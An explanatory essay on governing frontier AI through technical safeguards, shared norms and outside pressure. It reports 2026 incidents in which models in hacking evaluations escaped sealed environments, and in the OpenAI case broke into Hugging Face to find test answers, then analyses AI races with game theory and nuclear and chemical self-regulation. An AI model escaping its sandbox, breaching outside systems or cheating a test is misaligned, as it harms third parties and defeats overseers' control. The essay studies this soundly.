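# Governing advanced AI through technical safeguards and shared norms among rival developers

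## What this kind of governance is and what it is for

The governance of advanced AI includes the laws, company policies, technical standards and informal expectations that shape how people build and use the most capable AI systems. Part of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This part deals with how these rivals can hold themselves and one another to safe conduct through engineering, agreed rules of behaviour and outside pressure.

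The practical problem is that each company wants the others to be careful but has reason to fear being careful alone, because care takes time that competitors can use to pull ahead. When OpenAI (2026) found that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, it imposed strict controls on its own infrastructure while it repaired the holes, and said publicly that this would slow research. Any rival that made no such change stood to gain whatever ground OpenAI lost.

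AI companies that want to be careful still face pressure not to be. In September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump all discouraged them from doing so. This kind of governance therefore has to let a company be careful without losing by it, and let everyone else find out whether the company is being careful, which is a narrower aim than making companies care about safety.

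### One hazard and three kinds of safeguard

In the summer of 2026, several frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' computers during safety tests. Before releasing a new model, developers run these tests to learn how well it can hack. They give the model a target and hidden information to steal, in a test environment that should have no open route to the internet.

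OpenAI's models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, although Anthropic's instructions told the models they had none.

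Technical safeguards are measures built into a model, its training or its computers that prevent, limit or reveal dangerous behaviour. Examples include training a model to refuse to attack real systems, filters that block hacking requests, sealed test environments, and monitoring that raises an alarm when a model strays. Anthropic judges that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. But both companies had switched the filters off for the test to measure what the models could do at full strength, so safety depended almost entirely on the test environment staying sealed.

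That choice was defensible, but a developer makes such choices alone and out of sight, and could make the same one next month for a worse reason, such as a release date. A technical safeguard protects people only while somebody keeps it in place, and engineers cannot settle by technical means who decides whether to keep it.

A shared norm is a rule of conduct that competing developers accept and expect one another to follow, whether or not a law requires it. Rivals might agree, for instance, that nobody tests an unfiltered model until a second team has looked for a route to the internet, and that whoever finds a break-in tells the others within days. The developers had no such written agreement in 2026, but a custom of disclosure was beginning to form, and it helped expose a fault that had affected four developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to start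 searching its own records two days later. The search turned up the fault, which Irregular had not known about, and by the end of July Irregular had told the other developers concerned.

The custom then weakened. The four companies made their announcements separately over seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Google came last, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal had the story first. Google had felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Its staff had contacted the affected organisations, though, and there was no agreed rule on publicity. When an expectation is unwritten, each company decides for itself what it covers.

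Writing the norm down would not be enough either, because a company can break it without being seen. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and if Anthropic had stayed silent, its competitors would have had no obvious way of finding out. A security researcher quoted in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) thought there might well be other victims and said, "We don't really know the scale of the problem." Rivals also need some agreement about what careful testing is before they can hold one another to it, and specialists disagree. The long-standing practice is to seal off the test environment. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and others think some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, because an artificial test can fail to show what a model would do in the real world.

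Social safeguards involve people outside the developers' technical teams. They include pressure and protection from whistleblowers, liability, insurers, civil society and public scrutiny. This pressure came quickly in July 2026. One day after OpenAI's announcement, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported calls for regulation. Within the week, AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026).

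All of this followed the break-ins. Public anger usually follows an event, in this case an intrusion into someone else's systems. The damage was modest compared with what people fear from such models, but the first incident involving a more dangerous capability might not be mild. Some social safeguards can act earlier. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and an employee may speak up before anything goes wrong. ABC News reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning shortly before the industry's leaders called for a slower pace, although the timing does not prove that he influenced them.

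The three kinds of safeguard work better together. Outsiders can compare a company's promises with records from a test environment. Journalists and employees can hold the company to a written norm, which they lacked in Google's case. The prospect of an outcry or a lawsuit gives managers a reason to leave a safeguard on when a deadline is close.

### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

Governance requires writing rules, checking that companies follow them, and acting when they do not. Forms of governance fall on a scale according to who does each job.

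Self-regulation is at one end, with the industry writing the rules, inspecting companies and punishing them without legal backing. The hacking tests of 2026 came close to this, because the developers set the conditions with a supplier they chose, searched their own records and decided what to publish. Direct regulation is at the other end, with a government doing all three. The European Union's AI Act is towards that end, with detailed duties for developers, a public oversight structure and heavy fines. *Governing AI With Intelligence*, a 2024 essay by the legal scholar Urs Gasser in Issues in Science and Technology, put Canada, Brazil and China among the countries that favoured government-led rules, and Japan, Singapore and India among those that relied largely on self-regulation and technical standards.

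Co-regulation lies between the two. Industry writes or runs the rules, and government approves, supervises or enforces them. Its best-known version is "enforced self-regulation", which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), building on an earlier proposal by Braithwaite. Each firm drafts rules to fit its own business, and a public regulator approves them or sends them back as too lax. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the checking, and breaking the approved rules is against the law.

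This kind of governance is attractive for AI because developers understand the technology better than regulators do. In 2025 few regulators could have written a sensible rule about the network settings of a hacking test, and any rule they did write might have been out of date within months. The drawback is that a firm with this knowledge also knows better than the regulator where to leave gaps in the rules.

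Polycentric governance is rule-making by several independent centres of decision that take account of one another, with no single authority over them all. It can combine a company's policy, an industry standard and a statute, so it does not occupy a single point on this scale. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the word "polycentric" to the study of government in a 1961 article about American metropolitan areas. Many reformers of the time saw the patchwork of cities, counties and special districts around a large town as chaos and wanted to replace it with one government. The three scholars replied that many independent bodies could work as a system if they took account of one another, made agreements and had some way of settling their conflicts. Elinor Ostrom developed the idea further, first in studies of police departments and later in her work on fisheries, forests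 and irrigation systems managed by their users, from which she drew her design principles.

Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, describes AI governance as already polycentric, meaning that it has many centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities and no single body has the final say. That description is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the arrangement works well. The condition that mattered in 1961 was that the centres take account of one another, and four companies that announce the same fault over seven weeks do this poorly. Having many centres also gives lobbyists more places to seek influence. Gasser notes that industry lobbyists often work across jurisdictions and promote their preferred approach in several forums at once. A large company can afford this far more easily than a small charity can.

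### What each party can see and do

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists AI labs, suppliers of computing hardware, states, standards bodies, civil society and the media among the key actors, and examines the levers each holds. Outside auditors, insurers and users belong on a working list too. Anyone designing a governance system needs to know how much each party can find out and what it can do about what it finds.

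| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training, internal tests, unreleased models, incident records | Delay or restrict a model, keep safeguards on, warn rivals, publish |
| Chip and cloud firms | Who buys or rents large amounts of computing power, but often not for what purpose | Refuse a sale, suspend a service, report unusual use |
| Governments | Whatever law or agreement entitles them to see | Legislate, inspect, fine, test models, protect whistleblowers |
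| Auditors and outside evaluators | Whatever the developer's contract or the law opens to them | Test claims, report faults, withhold approval |
| Employees | Daily practice, including shortcuts | Object, report, resign |
| Insurers | What applicants disclose, and claims across many firms | Raise prices, refuse cover, require precautions |
| Civil society, including the press | Public documents, leaks, the behaviour of released models | Investigate, campaign, sue |
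| Users | How the finished product behaves | Report failures, change supplier, write safety terms into contracts |

The groups that know the most about advanced AI are mostly not the ones with the power to impose rules. Developers know nearly everything about their own models, but they have the most to lose by acting alone. Governments can compel companies to act, but often know little about a model until its developer gives them access. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website (Fortune, 2026), leaving outsiders unsure how firm the agreements were.

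Outside evaluators are the most likely link between technical safeguards and shared norms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. But this access helps developers more than the public if evaluators can publish little of what they find, and both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, as Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026).

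The outside firms that test models need oversight too. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic later widened its search to some 481 million transcripts and identified four hacking tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four. Constantin concludes that the string of alarming breakouts was largely a problem of managing a supplier. That seems right for the tests Irregular ran, but it does not explain the Hugging Face case, where the models forced their own way out. The supplier problem is a reason for an agreement to cover more than the developers, because a pact that bound only them would have left out the firm where much of the trouble began.

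The choices in building such an arrangement come in a fairly natural order. The first questions are whether rivals would keep a rule they had agreed to, how competitors in other industries have managed, and how much of the work government should do. The designers then have to decide how to word the rule, how to check compliance, and what the penalty for breaking it should be. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, and the public has a stake in what they settle in private. The last and perhaps hardest problem is how to deal with developers who never join.

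## Working out whether rivals would keep a shared rule

Suppose the leading developers agree not to train a more capable model until outside testers have finished with the last one. Whether the agreement survives depends largely on what a company could gain by secretly breaking it. If a company would gain by breaking it whatever the others do, the agreement needs penalties. If a company would gain only when the others are breaking it too, good evidence that they are keeping it may be enough. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls the first situation a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt.

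### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. In a stag hunt, each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do, whether that is keeping the rule or breaking it. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag if they work together but only a hare each if they hunt alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare goes home with nothing.

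People usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did so when covering a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international framework to slow AI. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down. That is probably true, but it would also be true in a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a company would do if it knew all its rivals had slowed down.

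Some facts suggest that a rival would race ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the first company to build a technology can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also concede that latecomers can copy the leader's research, in which case being first is worth less and a company has less reason to break a shared rule.

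Other facts point to a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make them, to persuade rivals to slow down while their own company carried on.

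The risk of disaster is a better reason to expect a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers two rivals deciding whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from disaster, and q the chance that the builder loses control. A company that builds alone expects a payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero if neither builds. If its rival holds back, building is therefore worse than holding back once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal in size. If its rival is building, a company still prefers to build, since holding back would only let the rival win. Above the threshold, the game is therefore a stag hunt.

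Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise reject the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing raises the risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and is not in a racer's own interest.

These arguments concern the whole AI race, but most shared norms have lower stakes. A company that skips a week of testing probably does not expect to cause a catastrophe, so the same rivals could be in a stag hunt over superintelligence and a prisoner's dilemma over test procedures. Each rule therefore has to be analyzed separately. Rivals could also be in a deadlock, where each would rather they both broke the rule than both kept it. Neither would then gain from an agreement to keep it, even if the public wanted one.

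### What repetition changes

Developers release models every few months, so a company that breaks a rule today has to face its rivals' reaction. For two companies that have agreed on a rule, the table gives one company's profit per period, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the rule | 10 | 1 |
| Company breaks the rule | 15 | 4 |

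If the companies play once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by breaking the rule whether the other keeps it (15 rather than 10) or breaks it (4 rather than 1). Suppose instead that play continues indefinitely and that a breach ends cooperation for good, leaving both companies with 4 in every later period. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period.

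Keeping the rule forever is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, which equals 10/(1 − d). Breaking it now is worth 15 + 4d + 4d² + …, which equals 15 + 4d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that keeping the rule is at least as good when 10 ≥ 15(1 − d) + 4d. That simplifies to d ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 4), or 5/11, about 0.45.

A company would meet this low threshold even if it valued next quarter's profit at half of this quarter's. But the calculation assumes that the rival notices the breach within one period. If the breach stays hidden for k periods, the company collects 15 in each of them before its profit falls to 4, which is worth 15(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + 4d^k/(1 − d). Keeping the rule is at least as profitable when 10 ≥ 15 − 11d^k, so d^k must be at least 5/11. With k = 4, d must be at least about 0.82, and with k = 12, about 0.94. Inspections lower the required d by shortening k, and fines lower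 it by reducing the profit of 15.

A race with a decisive prize lowers the discount factor d, which reflects both a company's patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which cooperation is still worth something. Suppose patience alone would give a d of 0.95, and somebody takes an unbeatable lead with probability h in each period. Then d is 0.95(1 − h), and with k = 4 the rule fails once h passes about 14 percent. The prize can also raise the temptation to break the rule. If being the only one to break it were worth 30 instead of 15, d would have to be 0.77 even with prompt detection.

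How close AI is to this situation is disputed. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make development more like a game played once, but they also think the race may never end, with companies always trying to stay ahead. Plans to go public can also lead companies to give the near future more weight. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for share offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

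### A single race for a decisive prize

If there is only one race, nobody can punish a breach afterwards. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this case. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

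Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own. In the first case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ is at least en.

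If each team knows its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble most. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. That is the most safety the leader can afford, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

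| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information raises the risk because teams can see when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can see that caution will probably lose it the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Without that knowledge, teams choose for the average case and are more careful. However, when enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know one another's strength than for each to know only its own.

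Rivals need information about one another's conduct to sustain an agreement. The teams in this model choose once and cannot react, so the information they have concerns their strength, and nobody learns whether anyone is keeping a promise. The model therefore does not show that rivals should keep secrets from one another. However, evidence of conduct often reveals strength as well. When an inspector reports that a company has kept to a limit on capability, its rivals also learn how near they are to catching up.

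### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four of them correspond to numbers in the example above, and the fifth, trust, is the probability p that a company assigns to its rival keeping the rule.

| Condition | In the example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
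| High trust | p | Openness about intentions and actions |
| Shared upside: both gain a lot if both keep the rule | Raise the 10 | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure: a company loses little by keeping the rule alone | Raise the 1 | Customers who stay with a careful supplier |
| Low advantage: a company gains little by breaking the rule alone | Lower the 15 | Liability and regulation |
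| Shared downside: both suffer if both break the rule | Lower the 4 | Liability, regulation and customers who avoid unsafe products |

On this account, a company should cooperate if keeping the rule has a higher expected payoff than breaking it, given p, its estimate of the probability that its rival will keep the rule. In the one-period game, no amount of trust is enough, because breaking the rule has a higher payoff whether the rival keeps it or breaks it.

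Repetition changes that. With d = 0.9 and prompt detection, two companies that each keep the rule for as long as the other does will earn 100 each in total. A company that breaks the rule against such a rival gets 51 and leaves the rival with 37, while two companies that break it from the start get 40 each. This is now a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues suggest a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be. A company does better by cooperating if it sees at least a 6 percent chance that its rival will too. With d = 0.5, that chance must be at least 75 percent. Impatient companies therefore need to trust each other far more, which is a problem because a fast race probably makes them both impatient and suspicious.

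Some of these conditions can also work against each other. For example, close competition makes breaking the rule more valuable, so each company has more reason to expect its rivals to break it. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. Such a promise could reduce some of the competitive pressure on a leading developer, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether the project qualified.

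### Races in which rivals can respond

In newer models, firms can observe each other and adjust their behavior. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

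Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety research. If both firms race instead, each gains extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these amounts are 0.5 and 1. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms are in deadlock, because they earn more when both race, and lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in a stag hunt, because either outcome can be an equilibrium but both firms prefer pacing. Above 1, always racing is not an equilibrium.

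A leader may race on recklessly for a very small gain. In one example, the disaster rate is 0.9 and the rival always races. The leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races on, about 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it gets if it slows until the rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models until they deploy them. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. A firm that races in secret builds a lead and keeps it after its rival finds out, whereas the company in the earlier table drops straight to 4. The figure of 0.82 is therefore probably too optimistic for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, so k may grow just when it most needs to shrink for an agreement to hold.

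Faster detection does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that stopping is permanent and that each firm fears its rival may be the sort that never stops. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together on a set date. With faster news, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Once the average delay is below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it left the average delay between these two thresholds.

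### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models have two players, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. If four companies each have an independent 95 percent chance of keeping a rule, there is an 81 percent chance that all four will keep it. With twenty companies, the chance falls to 36 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. A research programme is not a frontier developer, so 72 overstates the number of developers an agreement would need to cover.

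Companies can also become less careful as their number grows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

The companies are not equal either. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. A rule that holds everyone in place suits the leader best. Suppose joint compliance brings the leader 14 and the follower 6, instead of 10 each, with the other payoffs unchanged. With prompt detection, the leader will keep the rule if its d is above 0.09, but the follower needs 0.82. A designer who looked only at the average would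 expect the agreement to hold and would not foresee the follower leaving.

Companies may not know the payoffs, or may disagree about them. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company that estimates the risk at 15 percent is in a stag hunt, where it prefers to hold back if the other does, and one that estimates it at 3 percent wants to build whatever the other does. The worried company cannot rely on the other to hold back, so its own good intentions are not enough to sustain a shared rule.

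People may not respond to risk in the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change players' choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models, and the researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. A paid game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the results give some reason to doubt that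 high risk estimates alone will slow a race.

In that experiment, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the player who takes the risk also bears it. Real accidents can harm people who have no say in the decision. If a disaster does a thousand units of damage to the public and three to the company, the company will count only the three. A deadlock can arise because both companies may be right that they gain from racing when others bear most of the damage.

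Companies can also suffer from a rival's accident, through lost public trust or new restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Let x be the loss that each company expects when anyone breaks the rule, and assume that a second breach adds no further danger. The payoffs of 15, 1 and 4 all fall by x, and with prompt detection the rule holds if d is at least (5 − x)/11. With x = 3, this threshold is only 0.18. Once x passes 5, a company no longer gains by breaking the rule alone, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

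The reply is right that shared losses make cooperation easier, but they do not necessarily make a company careful on its own. If the rival is already breaking the rule, the company loses x whatever it does, so it still does better by breaking the rule too (4 − x) than by keeping it (1 − x). Fear of a rival's accident is therefore a much stronger reason to want a rule than to keep one that the rival ignores.

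### Signs that a diagnosis is wrong

If companies keep paying for a safeguard long after their rivals have dropped it, they are probably not in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. One pause after a serious failure is weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, since the company had repairs to make. A months-long pause while its competitors kept training would be much stronger evidence.

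If companies are in a stag hunt, they should slow down once they have good evidence that their rivals have done so. They should also welcome outside confirmation of their own good behaviour, because it gives rivals a reason to reciprocate. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for others is consistent with a stag hunt. Anthropic's and OpenAI's attempts to control what evaluators publish are less consistent with one, although the need to protect trade secrets may explain them. A company that speeds up despite solid proof of its rivals' restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, even if its executives say otherwise.

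A designer who has modelled the right game may still have the wrong numbers in it. Breaches that cluster before a product launch or a share offering suggest that d is lower than the designer thought. If breaches are discovered mainly through leaks, months later, k is too low. If an agreement fails when one company falls behind, with penalties and detection unchanged, the designer has probably treated unequal rivals as equals. The designer may also have miscounted the players, most obviously if the first serious breach comes from a developer, perhaps a Chinese one, that nobody had included in the calculation.

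## Learning from industries in which rivals police one another

Rivals find a shared rule easier to keep when one company's accident hurts them all and when breaking the rule soon does a company more harm than good. Operators of American nuclear plants, chemical makers, stockbrokers and companies that certify websites have all tried to create these conditions through rules that competitors helped to write or enforce. Their results differ a good deal, mainly because they respond differently to companies that ignore the rules.

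### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Barnett and King recount in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that electric utility shares generally fell afterward, even though other utilities had played no part in the accident. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and police standards higher than the federal regulator's. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged the result a surprising success for self-regulation.

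INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects. Around 2010, when the industry ran 104 reactors, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to every site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched operators in simulator exercises. INPO is somewhat smaller today, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

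INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never learned the grades, but the operators' mutual insurer could look at them, and it charged well-run plants less. The insurer also expected its customers to belong to INPO or show they had equally good oversight elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant, and INPO told it about serious problems at particular sites.

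The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this system. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and a company executive forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO had warned the company's leaders about declining performance after an inspection in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5. INPO came back early for its next inspection, wrote to the chief executive and sent Pate to see him privately, but by late 1986 the grade had improved only to 4. Meanwhile, operators were sleeping on shift and playing video games in the control room. One person the company later interviewed described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

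The plant closed because of engineers' reports to the NRC, not INPO's warnings. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make its operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers without result, then went to the NRC. The agency checked their information and ordered the reactors to shut down on March 31, 1987, as Stello (1988) told its commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

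INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It told a board committee that the company's recovery plan would not last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. It rated the plant 5 again, and Pate asked the company to show his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. In March 1988 the company announced that its chief executive would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

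The dates suggest that INPO had less influence at Peach Bottom than people in the industry came to remember. INPO knew about the trouble for 27 months while the plant kept running, and the reactors stopped only when insiders spoke to a public body with the power to close them. Pressure from peers then helped remove a management that the shutdown had already discredited.

Peers can also miss a danger altogether. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel head (NRC, *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*). Neither the regulator nor the industry had expected it. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reported on a leaked INPO document that blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem.

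American reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they had in the 1980s, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when almost every firm in a concentrated industry joins a scheme at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with.

The arrangement now faces a new test. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO, but several nuclear startups are balking at joining. The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, is also easing its oversight a little. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (NRC, 2026) describes changes that cut the agency's baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, on the grounds that the industry's performance has improved.

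### Chemical makers and a code without penalties

The chemical industry faced a similar crisis in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

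The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred recommended practices, but the codes set no targets. One code called for ongoing reductions in waste, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. By 2000 the association had not expelled any company for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox took up that remark as the question for their study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

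Unlike INPO, Responsible Care left out many firms, so King and Lenox could compare members with nonmembers. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

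Members were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left the programme during the period, so the second test had little variation to measure. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

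Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. Companies that find pollution hard to cut may join for advice, and they would look bad whatever the programme did. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If emissions at plants like the one in Louisiana change when their owners join for such reasons, the programme is the likely cause.

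The study found that, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent non-member plants. Plants in general were cutting this pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of typical reductions. The method fails if a company uses what it learns at one plant at another, as Dow might between New Jersey and Louisiana, although the study's statistical checks were meant to detect this.

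King and Lenox suggest how a safety programme could make companies worse. When good and bad companies display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to single out the bad ones, which then face less pressure and can relax.

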